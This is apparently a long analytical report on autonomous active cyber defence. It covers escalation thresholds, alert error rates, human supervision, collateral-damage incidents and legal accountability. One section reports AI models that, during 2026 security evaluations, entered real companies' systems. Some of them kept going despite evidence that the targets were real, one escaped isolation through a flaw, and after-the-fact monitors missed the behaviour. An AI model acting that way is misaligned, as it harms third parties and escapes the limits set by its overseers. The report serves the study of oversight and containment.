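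Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four principles. First, software should act only within a declared "autonomy envelope" that sets out permitted actions, forbidden targets, time limits and safe fallback modes, similar to the operating envelopes that Kang and colleagues propose. Second, outsiders should be able to audit every action, using protected logs that connect the event, the software's assessment and the version of the policy it followed. Third, operators in neighbouring jurisdictions should agree on terms, channels and notices before an incident. Fourth, the software must request human approval, or fall back to a safe mode with less authority, as soon as it crosses any of four thresholds.

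The thresholds, set by operators and regulators, cover time (presumably how long the software has been acting alone), confidence, risk and "externality", which is the effect on systems that belong to others. Suppose the navy allows ten minutes, requires 90% confidence, accepts only low risk and permits no effect on outside systems. If the software has 97% confidence that it has found the intruder's server, it may block the server at the boundary for ten minutes. Even at 99.9% confidence, it must not enter the server, because that would affect a third party and crossing any one threshold is enough to rule out the action. If the measures were combined into a single score, high confidence could hide that effect.

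A practical weakness of the rule is that the software has to estimate the effect on third parties itself. It has detected no other users on the rented server, so it might estimate that effect as zero. The navy should treat an unknown effect as above the limit.

The principles also contradict each other on decoys. Yazdinejad and colleagues list deception among the actions an envelope might permit automatically, then include it among the triggers for calling a person. Under the second rule, the grid's software should probably have called a person before it set up its decoys. An operator who adopts the scheme will have to choose one rule, and a decoy on the operator's own network seems mild enough to permit automatically.

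One proposal is to measure how often a system escalates a decision to an officer unnecessarily and how often it fails to escalate one when it should. Unnecessary escalations matter too, because an officer who receives too many requests can't give any of them much attention.

### A thousand alerts a day

A hypothetical network records a million events a day, such as logins and connections, ten of which are malicious. Its detection software seems excellent because it catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

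- Real alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

The software therefore raises about 1,010 alerts a day, with about a hundred false alerts for every real one. Harmless events are so much more common than malicious ones that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms.

If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alert, checking about 1,000 alerts a day takes about 84 hours, which would require eleven analysts working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Even with that many analysts, an intruder could copy a lot of files in the five minutes each check takes.

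Letting the software act on every alert is no better. If it isolates a machine for an hour each time, harmless users and services lose about 1,000 machine-hours a day. A simple comparison shows when immediate action is worthwhile. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, H the harm that prompt action prevents when an alert is real, and C the harm the action does when the alert is false. Acting at once is better than doing nothing if

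p × H > (1 − p) × C, or H ÷ C > (1 − p) ÷ p

With these figures, (1 − p) ÷ p is about 101, so the harm prevented must be roughly a hundred times the harm of a mistake. Slowing one connection for a minute may well pass that test, but disabling a server that other people use almost certainly won't. The navy also can't estimate C for a server whose users it doesn't know.

A further check can greatly reduce the number of false alerts. If it confirms 90% of the real alerts but only 1% of the false ones, about nine real and ten false alerts remain each day, which one analyst can check in just over an hour and a half. Prompt action on these alerts is then justified if acting on a real one prevents only slightly more harm than a mistake causes. However, the check also rejects about one malicious event a day, on top of the one the detector misses every ten days or so.

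A reasonable middle course for the navy is to let software take brief, minor steps on the navy's own network for most alerts, and to use the extra check to pick out the few that deserve a person's time. An officer can then spend an hour on each proposal that would affect somebody else's computer, because there will be few of them.

The calculation is optimistic in some ways. The extra check helps this much only if the two methods make unrelated mistakes, and a large backup might look suspicious to both. False alarms also come in bursts, for example during maintenance, and an intruder can cause a burst to hide the real alert. However, an intrusion usually produces several malicious events, so missing one doesn't necessarily mean missing the intruder.

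### How well people supervise

Even an officer with enough time may not use it well. Bode describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output over one's own judgement, as one of the best-documented biases in people's work with machines. It gets stronger under the pressure and stress typical of war. Bode also points out that giving people and machines the tasks each does best, as militaries often hope to do, creates new weaknesses. This is partly because people are bad at staying vigilant, which they must do when supervising software that is usually right.

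Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, because people who have seen hundreds of false alarms begin to dismiss alerts without looking. With the figures above, an analyst who dismisses every alert is right 99% of the time but misses every attack the software caught. An officer who trusts the software and approves every alert that passes the extra check is wrong about half the time. A supervisor's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the supervision works.

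Few experiments seem to have measured how quickly security analysts override automated defences or how often they wrongly defer to them. The cyber range test by Nyberg and colleagues comes fairly close, but its five human participants defended the network themselves. The test therefore does not show whether they would have noticed a mistaken shutdown by an agent, or how long they would have taken to reverse it.

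Drills can fill part of this gap. They are one way to estimate P_int, the probability of a timely override in Kang and colleagues' framework. But a drill in which everyone knows something is wrong mostly measures whether staff can reach the controls in time. A more useful drill would hide mistakes among correct actions without telling staff when to expect them.

Suppose the navy hides 50 mistaken isolations among 200 correct ones, and the staff stop 30 of the mistaken isolations and 10 of the correct ones. They have caught 60% of the mistakes and wrongly stopped 5% of the correct isolations. The navy needs both figures, because staff who stopped every isolation would catch all 50 mistakes but leave the network undefended. It should also record how much damage each mistake did before someone stopped it.

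Better displays might also help. Devitt suggests that an autonomous platform's log could compress long uneventful periods and draw attention to changes or ambiguity. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel, works in a similar way, with remote operators taking over when it has to avoid a collision. For the navy, this could mean grouping forty alerts from one maintenance job into a single entry, and interrupting the officer only if the software is about to act on a machine on the fleet's list. The grouping needs care, because an intruder could go unnoticed if his alerts were grouped with those from maintenance.

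### Whether rules on autonomous weapons apply

The US military's detailed rules on human judgement over autonomous weapons do not cover software like the navy's. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* mentions an exemption for cyber weapons in the previous version too, and adds that the policy never required a "human in the loop" for weapons in general. Military cyber operations are still subject to the law of war and rules of engagement, but not to the directive's own tests and approvals.

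Some of its requirements would suit cyber defence well. An operator must be able to see which actions the system will perform and which are left to people, get clear feedback on its status, and know how to switch its functions on and off. A weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input before continuing.

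Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. One exception covers supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people on board against attacks too fast or too numerous for a slower response, provided the systems target only objects. The easier approval process therefore depends on supervision and local defence as well as speed. In cyber defence, a similar distinction separates blocking traffic at the navy's own network boundary from entering a server abroad.

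Adopting the directive for cyber operations would leave open how much human judgment is required. Its central standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no agreed meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The article notes that the United States described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, since the right level depends on the circumstances. In the article's example, a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one. It is similarly unclear whether an officer's approval to act against one server still applies after the intruder moves to another.

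In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That deadline has passed, so anyone who relies on the exclusion for cyberspace should check whether a later version keeps it.

The UN talks are also unlikely to cover software that acts only on computers. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW gives their subject as "lethal autonomous weapon systems". Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* explains that, for 2026, governments asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument without deciding what kind it would be. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

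The report then went to the committee preparing for the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November. The word "lethal" and the link to conventional weapons suggest that blocking traffic, isolating machines and deleting malware all fall outside the talks. Software that cuts the power to a hospital could kill people, so states might still argue about including it.

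## Defensive actions that harmed bystanders

Attempts to defend computers have slowed a navy's network, stopped visa checks, grounded flights and cut families off from their home cameras. These are collateral effects, meaning unintended effects of a defensive action on people or systems other than its target. They have four main causes, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

| Cause | How it could happen to the navy | What would help most |
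|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The intruder fakes hostile traffic from the fuel depot, and the software blocks the depot | Independent evidence of who is attacking |
| Right target, shared with others | The navy disables the intruder's server and the clinic loses its bookings | Finding out who else uses the system |
| Right action, wrong time | The software isolates the fuel-ordering machine on the night the fleet sails | Up-to-date information about plans |
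| Faulty defensive software | An update to the blocking software contains an error and cuts off every outside address | Testing, and releasing updates gradually |

Dark Reading's *Senate Hearing Calls for Changes to Cybercrime Law*, which covers a 2014 hearing, distinguishes errors in identifying targets from harm to innocent third parties, such as the legitimate customers of a web host that someone takes down because of a few malicious ones. Better attribution would not help the legitimate customers, because the host really does serve the malicious ones.

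Incidents often have more than one cause, so a practical way to sort them is by the single change that would have spared the bystanders.

### The Welchia worm

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster used a flaw in Windows to infect more than 100,000 computers within a week. On 18 August a second worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and then scanned for more machines to infect. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) described it as apparently "a misguided attempt to do good". Welchia ran automatically once released, and whoever released it had no authority over any of these computers and no way to call it back.

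Much of the harm came from Welchia's search for new machines, in which it sent huge numbers of short test messages to see which addresses would answer. Rowe (2003), who ran technology services at Oakland University in Michigan, told colleagues on a mailing list that these messages had effectively stopped all traffic on the university's network. She also mentioned the effects of a power cut, so the worm may not have been the only cause.

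The US Navy had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised that worm, but the software did not recognise Welchia. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), web services on 50,000 computers of the Navy and Marine Corps network almost stopped. Symantec supplied an antivirus update on the Monday night, and by Wednesday morning the Navy had contained the worm and begun to clean up. Weaver (2003), a researcher at Berkeley, cited a report that three quarters of the network was unusable, and thought this should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

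The Navy was also unlucky, because it was about to install Microsoft's patch when Welchia arrived. It had been testing the patch for a month because earlier ones had caused trouble. An officer said afterwards that he wished they had installed it two days earlier. Caution about one's own defensive software can therefore do harm too, but the Navy could at least decide how to weigh that risk, while Welchia's author made the decision for everyone whose computers the worm infected.

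A month later the worm got into the US State Department's unclassified network. IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* reports that the department quarantined the network used by its visa-checking system, which held nearly 15 million records on suspected terrorists and other criminals. The checks stopped from noon until nine in the evening, and consulates issued no visas until the checks resumed. A spokeswoman said that the worm had never infected the checking system and that the department's precautions alone had caused the interruption.

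The two incidents had different causes. Welchia wrongly targeted Navy computers that didn't have Blaster, and a design fault let it search without limit. In the visa case, the department took a defensible step on its own network, but people around the world depended on a system behind it. Defenders who act only on their own network can therefore still harm outsiders.

Welchia's author programmed it to delete itself in 2004, too late to help the networks that it clogged within days of its release. It also failed at its apparent purpose of stopping Blaster, which was still spreading a year later.

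### Microsoft and No-IP

No-IP, a Nevada company, provides fixed names (hostnames) for computers and cameras whose internet addresses keep changing. Criminals used the service to communicate with infected machines. Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that two malware families relied heavily on No-IP and that Microsoft had detected them more than 7.4 million times in a year.

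On 19 June 2014 Microsoft asked a federal court for an order against No-IP without notifying the company. A week later the court put Microsoft in charge of the directory for 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft was supposed to divert requests for the malicious hostnames automatically and let all other requests through.

The diversion began on 30 June, and the filtering failed. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) attributes this to misconfigured Microsoft servers that could not answer the usual billions of daily requests. No-IP reported that the failure affected nearly 5 million hostnames and 1.8 million customers. Microsoft admitted only that "a number of" customers had lost service because of a "technical error". No-IP had an interest in reporting a high figure, but the failure is not in doubt. Ullrich's *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* (2014) also found that Microsoft could not properly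 filter and handle the requests, and described widespread disruption among legitimate customers.

By either side's count of malicious hostnames, Microsoft appears to have disrupted far more hostnames than it was targeting. A No-IP spokeswoman told Krebs on Security (2014), a news site, that Microsoft had listed more than 18,000 malicious hostnames, of which only a little over 2,000 were still active, while some four million hostnames were offline. That is about 2,000 hostnames offline for every active malicious one, or about 220 if all 18,000 had been active.

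Microsoft announced on 1 July that it had fixed the problem, but No-IP disputes this. Microsoft gave back 22 domains on 2 July and the last one on 3 July. Service took up to a day to return to normal after each transfer because corrections to internet directories take time to spread. In a press release, No-IP (2014) described how the outage affected individual customers. One man used cameras to check on his ageing father, who could live fairly independently because the family could watch over him. A student's newly published game stopped working and received bad reviews.

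Microsoft seized domains that criminals shared with millions of other people, and the filter meant to protect those people didn't work. Either a working filter or a narrower seizure would have prevented most of the harm. The same applies to redirecting traffic near the clinic's server, where the equipment must be able to handle all the bookings, even if they can be told apart from stolen files.

A judge approved the plan after hearing only from Microsoft. No-IP could have told the court how many requests its servers handled. It says it would also have removed the malicious hostnames if Microsoft had sent an email. Microsoft told the court that No-IP had not done enough about abuse despite numerous reports from security firms over the previous year, but when the companies settled, Microsoft acknowledged that No-IP had taken immediate corrective action once notified. An email might still not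 have been enough, but Microsoft could have tried one with little effort or risk, unless it had reason to fear that No-IP would warn the criminals.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers' Windows machines new rules for detecting a hacking technique. The rules referred to 21 pieces of data, but the software on the machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program had let the update through because it was written on the assumption that all 21 would be supplied.

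CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had reached about 8.5 million machines by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Many of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Six days later CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again.

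The crashes came from a software fault, not a mistaken containment action. No person or program had decided that any of these machines was infected, so an operating envelope that listed which machines the software might isolate would have made no difference. A gradual release would have helped a great deal, because CrowdStrike could have stopped it after the first few thousand crashes.

Authority to act was less of a problem than in the other cases, because customers had agreed to run the software on their own computers. But some had chosen to stay a version behind so that others would find the faults first. That setting applied only to the program, not to its detection rules, so they received the faulty rules anyway. A navy that tests each new version of its defensive software should check whether the vendor can change the software's behaviour without releasing a new version.

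The slow repair also matters for any envelope with a rollback column. Withdrawing the update took a little over an hour, but undoing its effects took days because the machines could no longer receive commands. The navy would have the same difficulty if its software isolated a computer so thoroughly that the order to reconnect couldn't reach it.

### Coreflood and the Volt Typhoon routers

Nobody seems to have reported any damage from the 2011 takedown of the Coreflood botnet, which had more than two million computers. According to the opening statement in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Taking Down Botnets* (2018), the record of a 2014 hearing, the takedown used the first court order that let the US government take control of a botnet through a substitute command server. The operation freed 90% of the infected computers in the United States, according to the same statement.

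Several precautions kept the risk low. The stop command, which investigators had analysed beforehand, did not affect anything else on the computers. According to Denning and Strawser, the replacement servers recorded the addresses of infected machines but not the machines' contents. The FBI alerted internet providers and gave foreign police the addresses of infected machines abroad. Microsoft updated its removal tool so that owners could delete the malware themselves.

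Volt Typhoon had hidden its traffic by passing it through hundreds of small American routers, most of them too old to get security updates. In an operation that the US Justice Department announced in January 2024, the FBI deleted the malware from the routers and blocked their connections to the machines that controlled them. It had tested the commands extensively on the same router models. The department said that the operation did not affect the routers' normal functions or collect the contents of anyone's communications. Owners could undo the changes by restarting their routers, but this left the routers open to reinfection. The FBI arranged to notify owners.

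The evidence that nobody was harmed is rather one-sided, because it comes mostly from the governments that ran the operations or from people who approved of them. If an operation had disabled an old router, the owner would probably have blamed the router's age. But an outage as large as No-IP's would have been hard to miss.

Judges approved both the Coreflood and No-IP operations, so the difference between them has more to do with what each put at risk if it failed. Only infected machines contacted Coreflood's command servers, so if the replacement servers had broken down, the owners could still have used their computers. Once Microsoft took over No-IP's directory, every No-IP customer depended on Microsoft's servers. Replacing something that only the attacker uses is therefore safer than replacing something that everybody uses, even with the same skill and court order.

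| Case | Who acted, and by what authority | What was automatic | Known effect on bystanders | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia, 2003 | An unknown person, with none | Everything after release | Web services on 50,000 Navy computers slowed, among other networks | About two days to contain it at the Navy |
| Visa checks, 2003 | State Department, on its own network | Unclear | No visas issued while checks were down | Nine hours |
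| No-IP, 2014 | Microsoft, by court order | Filtering of requests | Up to 1.8 million customers cut off, by No-IP's count | About four days |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | CrowdStrike, by contract | Delivery and use of new rules | About 8.5 million machines crashed | Mostly within a week |
| Coreflood, 2011 | FBI and partners, by court order | Stop commands | No damage reported | Owners removed the malware later |
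| Volt Typhoon routers, announced 2024 | FBI, by court order | Deletion and blocking commands | No damage reported | Owners could restart the router |

None of these cases is a clear example of the right action at the wrong time. Such mistakes may not be rare, though, because an organisation that isolates its own machine at a bad moment bears most of the loss and has little reason to tell anyone. Kang and colleagues had to invent their example, in which software mistakes a planned migration for ransomware.

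### AI models that left a security exercise

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their AI models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed environment built by an outside evaluator, Irregular, but the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The incidents show what can happen when written instructions are the main limit on what a capable model does, though they were not collateral effects of active cyber defence, because nobody was defending a network.

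According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Google's Gemini mistakenly entered three companies' systems in May during an exercise whose fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real.

Meta has disclosed less. It told Reuters that its model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) adds that Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* notes that the company had not named the affected organisation or the systems involved.

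Anthropic has published the most about such incidents. Its July 2026 report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, treats the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. The models had been told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, so they "arguably reasonably" mistook real systems for part of it.

Anthropic revised that view in September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the original three more closely. It concluded that its models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. It found no sign that they had pursued other goals or tried to hide their actions.

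The three models it studied closely behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they weren't. Its actions affected 15 outside systems, including one at a security company that it had not known existed.
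- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the episode from various points, however, the model usually continued, so stopping may have been luck.

The models had been given hardly any limits to disobey. "You have no internet access" was a false description, not an order to stay off the internet, and none of the instructions named the systems that the models were allowed to attack. A navy would make the equivalent mistake if it told its software that the supply network has no outside connections but didn't order it not to use one.

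Explicit limits seem to help. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But clearer signs that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, though it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the test was simulated.

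A rule such as "do not touch civilian systems" gives less protection than it appears to if the software also decides which systems are civilian. Software designed to complete a task can misread the evidence in a way that lets it proceed while still following the rule's wording. A list of permitted addresses leaves less room for this, and a separate program at the network's boundary can enforce the list without relying on the software's classification.

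Anthropic's tests of its monitors support that approach. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught behaviour of this kind. But a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. It repeated the model's mistake, which is the kind of shared failure that Ghanem's formula describes.

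Barriers outside the model can also fail. Irregular's environment was meant to be closed, and in a separate incident OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access. A navy would be wise to use both a precise instruction and a barrier, and to watch the traffic for signs that both have failed.

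Monitoring matters because victims may not notice an intrusion. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by its July post had not detected the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the fourth incident, which took place in January. The company found it in August and then searched some 481 million records for others. Repair can't begin until someone finds the mistake, so any estimate of the harm should include the time taken to find it.

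### What the public record leaves out

No autonomous counter-strike is publicly known to have harmed civilians in a war. Armed forces keep their cyber operations secret, so this could mean that it has never happened or that nobody outside the armed forces has found out. Staff at a hospital that lost its network might see only an outage, which in a war could have several other causes.

Denning and Strawser mention that an attempt to install surveillance code in a core router of Syria's main internet provider may have taken down the country's internet in 2012. Their source is a magazine article based on interviews with Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor. If the account is right, an intelligence agency cut off a whole country by accident, and the public learned of its role only through a leak. Even if it were confirmed, the outage wouldn't count as a collateral effect of active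 defence, because the operation was espionage.

The known cases are a biased sample. They became public because a court was involved, the outage was enormous or a company chose to disclose them. Nobody publishes a list of the addresses that defensive software has wrongly blocked, or of the operations that went well. It is therefore impossible to say how often active cyber defence harms bystanders, or whether automated responses do so more often than people.

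The defensive software in these cases also appears to have followed fixed rules. Welchia searched, entered and patched in the same way everywhere, and CrowdStrike's update crashed every machine that loaded it. These cases are good evidence of how far a single mistake can spread when software repeats it, but much weaker evidence about software that chooses its own response. Such software might avoid some of these mistakes and would probably make others that are harder to trace.

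## Who answers for collateral effects

Several people and institutions may have to answer for the same mistake, each in a different way. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The United States paid $28 million to China for the damage and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but nobody stood trial. According to Jain (2021) in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, a committee advising the war crimes prosecutor did not think the pilots or senior leaders should answer in court for a failure of the targeting process.

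The payments, the dismissal and the decision not to prosecute belong to four kinds of accountability, each with its own test.

| Kind | Who answers to whom | Test | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | One state to another | The act counts as the state's own and breaches an obligation to the other state | Stopping, apology, repair or payment |
| Criminal liability | A person to a court | The person committed a defined crime with the required state of mind | Punishment |
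| Civil liability | A state, company or person to whoever suffered the loss | The law recognises the loss and makes the defendant pay for it, usually because of carelessness | Compensation |
| Discipline | A member to their own organisation | The member broke an order or fell below the standard for the post | Reprimand, retraining or dismissal |

A state can owe reparation even if none of its officials committed a crime. An officer can also be removed from their post when the state has broken no international rule.

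### When the state answers for its software

A state can act only through people, so international law needs rules on whose conduct counts as the state's. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the conduct of a state organ, such as the navy or the police, always counts as the state's. Haataja argues, in a chapter of the book edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, that this conduct includes buying, programming and releasing autonomous software, which works toward the goal officials gave it even when it selects steps nobody foresaw.

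A state is responsible for its officials' acts even when they disobey orders, provided they act in an official capacity, so it can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the software exceeded its instructions. In a case decided in 1929, Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible because the men had used their uniforms and barracks. Responsibility for software likewise depends on whether the official who used it appeared to act for the state.

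Haataja imagines an official who secretly alters a worm like Stuxnet so that it also disrupts a competitor of the official's family business. The motive is private, but the state will probably still have to answer for the worm if it arrives through servers that other governments associate with that state.

Lawyers used to argue over whether a state had to be at fault to be responsible for a breach of international law, but the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility require fault only if the obligation that was breached requires it.

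It is harder to hold a state responsible for what a private operator does, because a company's conduct is not normally attributed to a state. Someone has to establish a link between the company and the state, and Haataja's examples from the Tallinn Manual show how much depends on that link.

| Link to the state | The state answers | The state does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic law gives the company governmental powers | The law lets a company protect government networks by passive means, and it hacks back to protect them | The same company commits crimes for its own profit |
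| The state instructs the company | Malware for an agreed operation spreads and damages systems in a third state | The company takes malware built for one target and uses it against another state |
| The state controls the operation | The company switches to an unplanned server in a third state to finish the job | While there, the company also steals a competitor's data |

The test for control is strict, requiring the state to have effective control of the particular operation. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for each of their violations.

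If a company licensed under the American programme of August 2026 chose its own targets, an injured state would find it hard to prove that the United States had effective control over the operation. It could argue instead that American law had given the company governmental powers. The United States might reply that a presidential memorandum is not such a law, although that would be hard to reconcile with its claim that the company has legal authority to break into computers. If officials approved each target, effective control would be much easier to prove.

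The injured state must also find out who caused the harm. The navy holds the logs of its own software, while the host state may have only an outage and a few foreign IP addresses as evidence.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known worry about autonomous weapons is that they could commit what looks like a war crime without leaving anyone to convict. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), the argument runs as follows:

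1. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent and knowledge. At a minimum, the accused must have known that the result would follow in the ordinary course of events.
2. The person who released the software neither wanted it to attack civilians nor knew that it would.
3. No court can convict the software, which is not a person.
4. Nobody else had the required intent or knowledge.
5. So nobody is criminally liable.

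The conclusion follows, but the second premise isn't true of everyone who releases such software. Jain considers three commanders. The first knows that the software will attack a civilian system, wants it to, and is guilty under the ordinary rules. The second has no reason to doubt the software and isn't culpable. The difficult case is the third, who suspects that the software may attack civilians and uses it anyway. That is recklessness, which is not enough for this crime under the Rome Statute.

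The same difficulty arises if the software only recommends a target and an officer approves it. The court then has to ask whether the officer was culpable in trusting the recommendation.

Jain argues that courts narrow the gap by inferring intent from what a person did and in what circumstances. If someone stabs another person in the stomach, a court will normally infer an intent to kill. When the Yugoslavia tribunal examined the shelling of a market in Sarajevo, it relied on the absence of military targets nearby. That tribunal also accepted recklessness, which the ICC does not. For software, judges could look at its test results, its known limits, the precautions its users took and where they used it.

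Suppose the navy's software attacked a civilian system in nineteen of twenty exercises and the commander had read the results. A court could conclude that the commander must have known what would happen, though the commander could still rebut that inference. "Must have known" is a stricter test than "should have known".

Critics object that this turns recklessness into intent. Jain accepts that it does in the most extreme cases, but points out that nobody can draw a sensible line between a commander who is certain and one who is 95% sure. That is fair, but it doesn't help with a commander who thought the risk was 20%. I would guess that most careless commanders are closer to that, so the gap remains wide outside extreme cases.

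The ICC also concentrates on the gravest crimes, so its prosecutor will not bring charges over a clinic's lost bookings. The prosecutor once brought charges over a single attack, but that attack had killed twelve peacekeepers.

Jain thinks punishing individuals would often be inappropriate in the cases that remain, because the error usually comes from poor training, faulty software or an institution's misreading of the law. Responsibility then belongs with the state or armed group that fought the war, which can be held responsible for negligence too. This worked after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because China was powerful enough to insist on payment, but it works less well for victims whose government doesn't want to press the claim. Jain also accepts that some individual wrongdoing may go unpunished.

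The argument about a gap also concerns international crimes specifically. Many countries punish people who kill through negligence, so an officer whose carelessness leads to a patient's death could face an ordinary criminal charge. In peacetime, an officer who sends software into a foreign server intends to enter it, and that may be a crime in the host state even if the officer had never heard of the clinic.

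### Software as a subordinate

Command responsibility is a separate form of criminal liability, for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. It could apply to some careless commanders because the Rome Statute holds military commanders liable for crimes they "should have known" about. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that software can be the subordinate and set out what a prosecutor would have to prove.

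| Condition | Points towards liability | Points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | The commander could limit the software's targets, watch it live and switch it off | It acted too fast to follow, or inside a closed network that nobody could reach |
| Knowledge | It reported a civilian target before it acted, or had confused civilian and military networks in an exercise | Its reports were unintelligible, or the commander judged them reasonably but wrongly |
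| Failure to prevent or repress | The commander ignored a known fault, or left the software in use after a crime | The commander took every necessary and reasonable measure |

The Rome Statute also requires a causal link between the commander's failure of control and the crime. Judges disagree about what this requirement means. Buchan and Tsagourias would consider it met if the commander could have acted but did not.

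Under the knowledge condition, commanders could not plead that the technology was too complicated for them. They would have to question what the software reported, install updates that made it better at recognising civilian networks, and limit which updates could install themselves, but they would not have to check every line of code. A commander who learned that the software was about to commit a crime inside an enemy's closed network, where no stop command could reach it, might have to warn the enemy.

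Programmers would seldom be liable in this way. Those inside the chain of command support the commander and don't choose the targets. A programmer outside it might share control in exceptional cases, for instance if they decide how the software responds to each situation and the commander relies on those decisions without question. Manufacturers would be liable, if at all, under other laws.

One objection is that software isn't a subordinate. Unlike a soldier, it doesn't understand orders, can't refuse unlawful ones and doesn't fear punishment. The Rome Statute also refers to crimes committed by "forces", and software can't have the guilty mind that a crime requires.

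Buchan and Tsagourias reply that a subordinate is defined by its place in an organised system of command, and that software has such a place. They think the software doesn't need a guilty mind, as long as it did something the law forbids, such as attacking a civilian network. They compare it to a soldier with a severe mental impairment who kills civilians. A commander who could have prevented the killing is guilty even if the soldier is innocent.

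That comparison is good, but it doesn't quite solve the problem, because the soldier is still a person whom the treaty covers. The Rome Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy, and a defence lawyer would certainly cite this rule. No court appears to have convicted a commander on this theory.

Command responsibility also creates a problem with incentives, because a commander could escape liability if the software was uncontrollable. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that command responsibility can't arise if software goes "rogue" and pursues a goal outside the framework of command. They say that no reasonable commander would use a weapon without control over it or reliable predictions of what it will do. But that bears on what the commander should have known, and the prosecutor also has to prove control. A simpler law would make it an offence to release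 software recklessly, whether or not anyone could control it afterwards.

### Compensation for an innocent owner

The clinic's owner will want compensation for the lost appointments more than a trial in The Hague. The owner could sue the navy's state in the clinic's own country, but courts generally refuse to judge another state's sovereign acts. Many countries make an exception for injury or property damage on their territory, but they disagree on whether it covers hacking from abroad. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a man's claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer in Maryland, because part of the wrong took place outside the United States. In 2022 the English High Court let a Saudi dissident sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones. The English exception covers personal injury and damage to tangible property, so it would help an injured patient more than a clinic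 that had lost only income.

The clinic could instead sue in the courts of the navy's own country, where the result depends on which country that is.

| Country | If officials acted lawfully and carefully | If they were careless | If the victim is a foreign clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The law on the Federal Police has long compensated uninvolved third parties | The state pays if an official culpably breached a duty owed to the victim | Doubtful after a military mission abroad |
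| Japan | Nothing under the State Redress Act, which requires an unlawful act | The state pays | Only if the clinic's country would compensate Japanese victims |
| United States | No general right to compensation | The government may pay, but not for discretionary policy decisions | No right to sue for an injury suffered abroad |

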